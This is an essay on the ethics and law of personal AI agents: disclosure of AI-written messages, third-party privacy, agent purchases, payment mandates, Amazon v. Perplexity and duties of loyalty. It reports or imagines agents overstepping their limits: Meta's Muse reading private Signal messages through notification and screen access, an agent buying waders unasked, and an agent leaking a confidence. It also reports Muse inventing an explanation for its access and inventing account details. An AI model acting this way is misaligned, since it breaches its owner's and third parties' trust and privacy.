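In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question by text. Some could choose from replies that an algorithm suggested. Using the suggestions made the conversation faster and more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions.

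Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found a similar result in 2024. People who described a personal situation felt more heard when the reply came from an AI system than when it came from another person, but they felt less heard when a label said that the reply came from AI.

The dislike may have more to do with the sender's effort than with the use of AI. Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to a friend about a personal matter and getting a supportive reply. Participants thought the friend had made less effort, and felt less satisfied with the friendship, when they learned that AI had helped with the wording. They reacted just as badly when the friend had help from another person.

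In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed them. If an owner would lose 1 unit of trust by disclosing and 2 by being exposed, and she cares only about her own reputation, she does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance will usually be that low, since people in another set of experiments, by Jakesch and colleagues, did little better than guessing when they tried to tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones.

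Owners therefore have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent, even when recipients would want to know, and reputation alone won't correct this. However, most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and involved strangers or imagined friends. People who have exchanged emails with agents for years may object less, or mainly when the message is personal.

### Secretaries and twin agents

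Undisclosed help can reasonably be defended. Secretaries have long written letters for their employers to sign, and nobody thought the recipients had a right to be told. A label on every message that AI had helped with would also give readers little information, because it would look the same whether the agent had corrected a comma or made up the whole reply. The label could also reduce the trust that Schilke and Reimann measured for people who need help with writing, such as those with dyslexia or those working in a second language.

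The comparison with a secretary is weaker than it first seems. People who wrote to a company director knew that a secretary might answer, and the director usually signed the letter. But few people would expect a hydrologist to employ someone to write to her friends. A good secretary also knew which letters to leave for the director to answer, and would not have kept up a warm correspondence with the director's old classmate.

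*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) takes a much stricter view. It describes "twin agents", which represent an absent employee's knowledge and opinions to her colleagues but should never impersonate her or commit to anything on her behalf. A twin agent might tell the hydrologist's colleague that she usually prefers daytime events, but it couldn't accept the panel for her.

Andersson and Elmqvist mainly argue that when a twin agent gives a surprising answer, a colleague can't tell why without asking the person it represents. If the hydrologist's agent says that she opposes a new flood map, the agent may have an inaccurate picture of her, she may really hold a view that her colleague didn't know about, or the language model may have made it up. People learn when to trust most software by seeing it fail, but colleagues rarely find out what the absent person really thought, so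 they can't learn where the agent goes wrong. This reasoning came from their design discussions for a system still under construction, not from an experiment.

They also argue that a simple AI label isn't enough. The agent should distinguish what the person wrote from what it has inferred, point to a source such as her project brief, and give the colleague an easy way to ask her directly. This would help with the flood map far more than a notice at the bottom of an email.

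For routine messages, an agent can write in its own name, as many human assistants do: "I'm her AI assistant. She is free on Thursday and would be glad to join the panel." The colleague gets his answer and can ask to hear from her if it matters to him. Disclosure isn't the same as his consent, but he can't refuse to deal with an agent he doesn't know about. Wellyanto and colleagues recommend generally disclosing AI involvement and obtaining consent, and would allow undisclosed impersonation only in a narrow range of low-stakes cases.

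### People whose messages are in the record

An owner's mailbox contains messages that other people wrote. The archive behind the imitation game included messages from 2,949 people who had not explicitly agreed to their use. The researchers removed names, looked messages up instead of training a model on them, and promised to destroy the data at the end, but a commercial agent might take none of these precautions.

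One person's consent can expose someone outside the conversation. In an example from *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who never consented. The EU's data protection supervisor proposed a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data appear in their messages, but the European privacy regulation it was meant for never became law.

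In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The company says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user asks, and doesn't automatically upload or index the message history. But one person's decision can make years of conversations searchable by AI, as Fortune (2026) points out, and the other people in those conversations aren't notified.

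The Jerusalem Post objects that one participant makes this decision for everyone in the chat, though it concedes that the situation isn't entirely new. The recipient of a letter could always show it to a friend. An agent, however, can search every letter at once and use what it finds elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies this movement of information between settings as a particular danger of agents with broad access. Privacy scholars use the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

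Suppose the hydrologist's sister replies to the October letter and mentions that she is looking for a new job. The agent stores this, and in December it writes to a mutual friend who works at the sister's company. To make the message warmer, it adds that the sister hopes to leave soon. The hydrologist did give the agent access to her email, but her sister had told her about the job search in confidence.

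*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) asks people about cases like this, such as whether they would be comfortable if a friend's agent automatically told others about their recent traumatic experience. The researchers suggest that agents could learn each person's boundaries, since a person may object to a disclosure that general norms allow. But an agent would then also need to build a model of the sister, and she hasn't agreed to that either.

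Wellyanto and colleagues would put the controls in the messaging service. It could notify the other person and let her refuse permission for a particular conversation or withdraw it later. This wouldn't help with ten-year-old messages from people who have died or can't be reached. It also fails when the software reads a copy on the owner's computer, as OpenAI's plugin does, because the messaging service doesn't control that copy.

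### Muse and private messages

Owners may not know what their agents can read. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having one ready by Monday. Aten said he had never allowed Muse to read his messages and remembered choosing not to, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

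Meta denied that its AI agent Muse had read users' private messages without permission. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said Muse can read Messages on a Mac only if the user turns on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a system setting that opens protected files. David Singleton added that a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections. But Aten said Full Disk Access was off at the time, as IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026) reports.

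In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) checked part of Meta's account. He wrote code that tried to open the Messages database on his own Mac without Full Disk Access, and the system blocked it. He tried again through another program that had this access, and the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission. He also thought Muse had made up its first explanation to Aten, which was that it had read his notifications. He thought nobody was likely to find out what had really happened.

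Seven weeks later, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, that Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't recall giving Muse access. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to see notifications on Android phones.

Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to find out how this could happen. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. It took the text from notifications on an Android phone and used the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. In both cases it bypassed the connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, and relied on permissions from the initial setup.

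The Reuters finding matters to the earlier dispute because software that can see the screen can read messages without opening the database. Reece's test ruled out only access through the database. Reuters tested Signal, not Apple's Messages, so its result doesn't prove that Aten was right, but it makes Meta's first answer look incomplete.

*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta called the cases isolated and said Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. A spokesperson said that Android users must opt in to notification access. On a Mac, users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm in the settings. Even if all of this is correct, a person can click "allow" on an accessibility request without realising that it gives Muse access to her encrypted messages. She has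 consented to the setting, but it is doubtful that she has consented to Muse reading those messages. The sister on the other end of the Signal chat has not agreed to either.

Other employees received messages about bank balances and childcare requests that weren't theirs, and feared Muse was mixing up accounts. Meta said the model had invented many of these. A member of its AI team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances belonged to real people. Employees also use different versions of Muse than the public does.

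Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. Users can opt out. When a user asks Muse about a message, the sender's words could end up in the interaction too, but the sender has no opt-out setting.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of disclosure. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It should cover an agent that chats with the hydrologist's colleague, but it is harder to apply to an email that the agent drafts and she approves, since the colleague is then arguably dealing with her.

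The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a form that software can detect, except when a tool only assists with standard editing. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose them, and a realistic copy of someone's voice can count as a deepfake. But the Act's duties on users don't apply to purely personal activity. If the hydrologist used a copy of her own voice to phone her sister, this rule wouldn't require her to disclose it, though the provider's duties would still apply.

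California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive that person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that pretends to be the hydrologist while accepting an invitation isn't trying to do either. An agent that sells her sofa comes closer to breaking the law. However, the law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all done by software. Many owners also use their accounts themselves, so those accounts may not count as bots.

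Laws on digital replicas protect the person being copied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends the state's protection against unauthorised use to cover a person's voice, including simulations of it. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right over realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance. Neither is aimed at agents that copy how someone writes or decides.

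California's rule on performers' contracts deals more directly with general permission. It covers contract terms that let a company use a person's digital replica in place of work she would have done herself. Since January 2025, such a term has been unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and she had no lawyer or union to represent her. The rule doesn't apply to an owner who turns on an email setting, but it reflects the same worry that people may sign away the use of their identity without knowing what others will do with it.

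European data protection law also gives only partial protection to the people an owner corresponds with, because it doesn't cover what an individual does with her own correspondence for purely personal or household purposes. Wellyanto and colleagues note that this exemption doesn't amount to permission from the other people involved. The exemption applies only to the individual, so a company that processes the messages for her needs its own legal basis.

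Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown procedure, modelled on American copyright law, that would let a person demand the removal of a clone made without her permission. Removing the clone would not help a friend who had already confided in it.

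## Buying and contracting for the owner, and how authority is proved

Unlike an unwanted email, for which the hydrologist may have to apologize, an unwanted purchase can leave her owing money. Suppose she emails a friend that her chest waders leak. She usually replaces them every three years, and this pair is three years old. Her agent, which has access to her credit card, predicts that she would replace them and orders a $340 pair from an outdoor shop. But her university has already promised her a pair, and she learns about the order when the parcel arrives.

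She may be able to send the waders back. In the EU and Britain, people who buy most kinds of goods online can withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who or what placed the order. American law has no such general right, so she would depend on the shop's returns policy. If the shop refuses, she can deny that she ever made a contract, dispute the charge with her card issuer, or claim against the company that made the agent. The first two options depend largely on authority, the legal power to bind her by acting on her behalf.

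### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency, which developed around people acting for other people, calls the person who acts the agent and the person he acts for the principal. If a human assistant had ordered the waders, a court would ask whether he had actual authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, he had it if he reasonably believed, from what the hydrologist had conveyed to him, that she wanted him to place the order. The instruction "Buy me some waders for under $400" would clearly give him that authority, and "Keep my field gear in working order" would probably give it by implication.

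Apparent authority protects the shop if it reasonably believes, because of something she said or did, that the assistant may buy for her. Suppose he has ordered from the shop for years and she has always paid. If she privately tells him to spend no more than $200 and he orders the $340 waders, the shop can still make her pay. She can then recover the loss from him because he disobeyed her.

If he had neither kind of authority, she would owe nothing, and the shop could claim against him for wrongly presenting himself as her agent. But she would lose this defence if she later approved the purchase, for example by wearing the waders to work.

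### Rules for electronic agents

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because the *Restatement* requires an agent to be a person, which can include a company but not a program. A program can't agree to act for anyone, and it has no money to compensate an owner it disobeys or a shop it misleads.

American law deals with automated purchases through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, its official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

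Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So the hydrologist can't escape the contract just because she never saw the order.

Section 14 doesn't make every automated order binding on the person it names, though, because the shop still has to connect the order to her. Another section of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. The shop can prove that it was in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. An order from a thief's program wouldn't meet this test. The Act also lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, but the waders order doesn't clearly qualify, because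 her own program made the mistake.

England has no equivalent of section 14, but its courts have reached similar results with ordinary contract law. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal treated an automatic ticket machine as making an offer on the car park's behalf. In 2007 the High Court accepted that software could commit insurers to policies that none of their staff had looked at. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could also handle contracts written partly or wholly in code. In both court cases a business had set up a machine to sell on fixed terms, whereas the hydrologist's agent decides what she buys, and its choices are much harder to foresee.

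### A purchase based only on a prediction

Actual authority depends on the agent's belief about what the principal wants, and that belief has to rest on what she conveyed to the agent. A predicted decision is also a belief about what she wants, but it can rest on other evidence. The hydrologist wrote to a friend about her leaking waders. A human assistant who happened to read that email and ordered a new pair would have made a sensible guess, but he would have lacked actual authority because nobody had asked him to buy anything.

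An owner who tells her agent to buy whatever it is confident she would want would probably have to pay for its reasonable mistakes. The case is harder if she only connected her card and left purchases switched on. If the agent is simply a tool, its orders are hers because she set it running. If a court instead applies the test for human agents, connecting the card shows that she allowed some purchases, but not necessarily the one in dispute. Treating the agent as a tool could therefore bind her to a purchase that a human assistant with the same evidence would have had no actual authority to make.

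Courts have barely begun to choose between these views. In August 2026, an American appeals court ruling on a dispute over a shopping agent on Amazon said there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

For an ordinary order, the shop has the stronger case because it received a valid card number and her correct address, and it couldn't know what her email said. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, which countries can choose to enact, would protect owners from unusual orders. Under it, the shop couldn't rely on an automated action if the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that. The rule wouldn't cover an order for one pair of waders, but it might cover an order for forty pairs placed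 at three in the morning.

A dispute with the card issuer also depends on whether she authorised the purchase. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The issuer has to prove that the use was authorised, and it will point out that she gave the agent the card herself. In the EU and Britain, the payment provider also has to prove authorisation, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough.

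### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, points out that payment systems are designed for a person who is present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or for proving what a user intended.

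The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to fill this gap. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the owner is away, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built around digitally signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers paying for it.

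If the owner is present, she sees the final order and signs for it. If she is away, she signs limits in advance. Suppose the hydrologist lets her agent buy outdoor equipment for up to $400 from one shop before Sunday. The purchase would then go as follows:

1. The agent works out what she wants done and drafts two "open" mandates containing the limits. They also contain the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check the agent's signature later.
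2. A program with no language model in it, called a trusted surface, shows her the limits and obtains her signature.
3. The agent picks the waders, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order, including the $340 price.
4. The agent creates "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the order that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
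5. The credential provider, which controls access to her payment details, checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a credential for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the hash matches its order and that the order is within her limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for the same order.
7. The shop and the processor return receipts showing that they accepted the mandates.

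AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to carry out every check. It also forbids the agent from presenting its open mandates again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Otherwise, the agent could use one $400 permission for several purchases. But the specification makes the agent itself responsible for following this rule, so another party would have to catch a violation.

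In a dispute, the parties gather the mandates and receipts, recalculate the hash, and confirm that all the documents refer to the same order. This gives them evidence of what the owner and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify who should win, how long the companies must keep the records, or how an owner can get them.

### What a signature proves

If the shop sells 800 items of outdoor equipment for under $400, any of them would pass the same checks. The hydrologist's signature proves that she authorised the limits, but not that she wanted waders. AP2 explicitly does not cover how the agent infers what its owner wants, which is the step where a predicting agent makes its mistake.

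She could sign narrower limits, such as one pair of chest waders in her size for under $350. Her signature would then be much better evidence that she wanted them, but the agent would have little left to predict. A signature also doesn't show that she read what she signed. And AP2 sometimes lets a shop rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the owner's credential. In a dispute between the owner and one of those providers, the list is weaker evidence than the credential would be.

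Mandates therefore help the shop if the agent buys the wrong thing within the limits. The record would make it harder for the hydrologist to deny the contract for the $340 waders. If the agent had spent $640 or bought from another shop, the mandate would help her instead, because she could prove that she never allowed the purchase.

ChatGPT Wallet avoids much of this uncertainty by asking the owner to approve each order. Steele reports that it gives the agent a payment token instead of the owner's card details. The wallet would have shown the hydrologist the waders on her phone before the order went through, and she would probably have refused them. Ortiz reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States on 2 December 2026.

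OpenAI says existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. They would help if the waders never arrived, but an owner who approved the order with her fingerprint could hardly claim it was unauthorised. OpenAI hopes to later let agents buy without approval for each purchase. If it does, its wallet will need some record of the limits an owner set, much like an open mandate.

Other wallets already allow more freedom. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay launched in July 2026 for users of Claude and ChatGPT. An owner puts money into it and can set a cap on purchases, such as $100, or require a notification before each one. A cap like that would have blocked the purchase of the waders, but the owner has to think to set it.

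In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a more general scheme, which can apply to reading a file or booking an appointment as well as to shopping. It extends the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the owner, a second identifies the agent, and a third, signed by the owner, links the two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. A website can check all three before it lets the agent in. South and colleagues also proposed translating permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules that software can enforce and the owner can inspect.

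| Scheme | What the owner approves | What the record would show about the waders |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, owner present | The final order | She signed for these waders at $340 |
| AP2, owner away | Limits on future orders | She allowed purchases of this kind up to $400 |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Each order | She approved these waders at $340 |
| PayBox with a $100 cap | A spending cap | The order exceeded her cap |
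| South and colleagues | A particular agent and what it may do | This agent was acting for her within a stated scope |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that can prove its owner's permission may also need the shop's permission. Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's own Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that the company had previously bought goods through accounts it managed, which risked making returns difficult, and had agreed to stop. Amazon then found Comet logging in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon.

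Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet agent was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon argues that a customer's consent doesn't give Perplexity the right to enter a site whose owner has told it to stay out. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that the "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also said that the agent made shopping worse for customers by interfering with its store's personalised features.

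Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. By that argument, if the hydrologist may log in and buy waders, software acting for her may do the same. Perplexity compared Comet to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

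On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Perplexity could have broken the federal law against computer hacking only if it had itself "accessed" Amazon's computers. But Comet runs on the customer's computer, which communicates with Amazon. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the page. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

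McCarthy adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents. They also said that their decision set no general rules for AI agents and didn't cover other kinds of claim. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether an agent can bind its owner to a purchase. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

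For now, a company in Perplexity's position probably doesn't break the hacking laws by letting its agent use a customer's account without identifying itself. The agent may still breach the shop's terms of service, and its owner might be the one who broke the contract. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court left contract claims open, and the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those users.

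The ruling may protect Muse and dots less. They normally work on cloud computers run by Meta and OpenAI, so the provider's machine connects to the shop's website. Cooley points out that more direct communication with a website, or greater autonomy, could change the result. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges also considered Comet's dependence on the user's direction. An agent that orders waders because it predicts its owner would want them has received much less direction than one told to buy them.

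Amazon has since turned to contract law and technical barriers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, which stay in secure storage. Amazon also filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August decision depended on how Comet works, so new facts could still change the outcome.

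Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can refuse to work with. The comparison is fair for a company that resells a restaurant's meals, but weaker for software that a customer uses in her own account. Still, a shop has good reasons, such as detecting fraud, to want to know when it is dealing with software. The tokens that South and colleagues propose would let an agent identify itself and prove whom it was acting for. They would also make the agent easier for a shop to turn away, and few companies will adopt them voluntarily if shops block agents that identify themselves but fail to catch disguised ones.

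### Commissions and the duty of loyalty

Amazon earns money from advertisements that a good shopping agent would ignore, but the agent's maker can have conflicting interests too. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Suppose, using invented rates, that one shop sells the waders for $340 and pays Meta 8%, while another sells the same pair for $310 and pays 2%. Meta earns $27.20 from the first sale and $6.20 from the second, so if Muse picks the first shop, Meta earns $21 more and the hydrologist pays $30 more. Meta earns nothing if Muse suggests a $9 patch from her local hardware shop instead.

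A human agent owes his principal a duty of loyalty. He has to act for her benefit in everything connected with the work, and he can't take payment from the other side without her informed consent. For her consent to be informed, she has to know the important facts, normally including that a shop is paying him and possibly how much. Commissions are allowed, and many travel agents live on them. But if he takes one secretly, a court can make him hand it over even if she can't prove a loss.

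That remedy would be useful for personal agents. Owners in Anthropic's Project Deal mostly didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. Under the ordinary rules, an owner who overpays by $30 has still made a valid contract and has no claim against the shop. If her agent's maker owed her a duty of loyalty, she could demand the $27.20 commission without finding the cheaper shop.

AI companies probably don't owe such a duty now. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lenders owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were openly pursuing their own sales. The court found one loan unfair, partly because the undisclosed commission made up 55% of the total charge for credit. A company whose agent promises to look after its owner's affairs has taken on more responsibility than a car dealer,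 but its terms of service may disclaim that responsibility.

Several legal scholars want legislators or courts to impose the duty. In 2016 Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding sensitive personal data should have obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. In 2024 Ian Ayres and Balkin argued that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge the companies behind them by objective standards of conduct, in some cases as demanding as those for human agents in positions of trust. For Muse, such a duty could require Meta to ignore commissions when ranking offers and to disclose them before the owner buys.

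In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the conduct the new duty would forbid. But law firms and investment managers also seek profit while owing duties to clients, and a statute can put the client's interests first. A more practical objection is that someone has to pay for the agent, and a ban on commissions might leave people without an agent if they can't afford a subscription. Charging every shop the same percentage would remove much of the reason to favour one shop over another, but Meta would still earn more when owners bought more.

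The duty of loyalty is also hard to define for an agent that acts on predictions. A human agent must follow his principal's lawful instructions, so if she tells him to buy the cheapest waders, he must buy them. When she has given no instruction, he must serve her interests. With an AI agent, the owner and the maker may disagree about whether the owner's interests are best judged by her habits or by what she would choose after reflection. The maker could defend almost any purchase by pointing to something in her record.

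A regulator could avoid part of that argument by testing the agent. It could give copies of the agent identical owners and requests, change only the commissions, and compare what they buy. If the purchases follow the commissions, the agent is serving its maker. The test wouldn't catch an agent that makes bad choices for other reasons, like the ones that recommended more expensive flights to wealthier users without earning anything from them. An owner harmed by such an agent would need to show carelessness rather than disloyalty.
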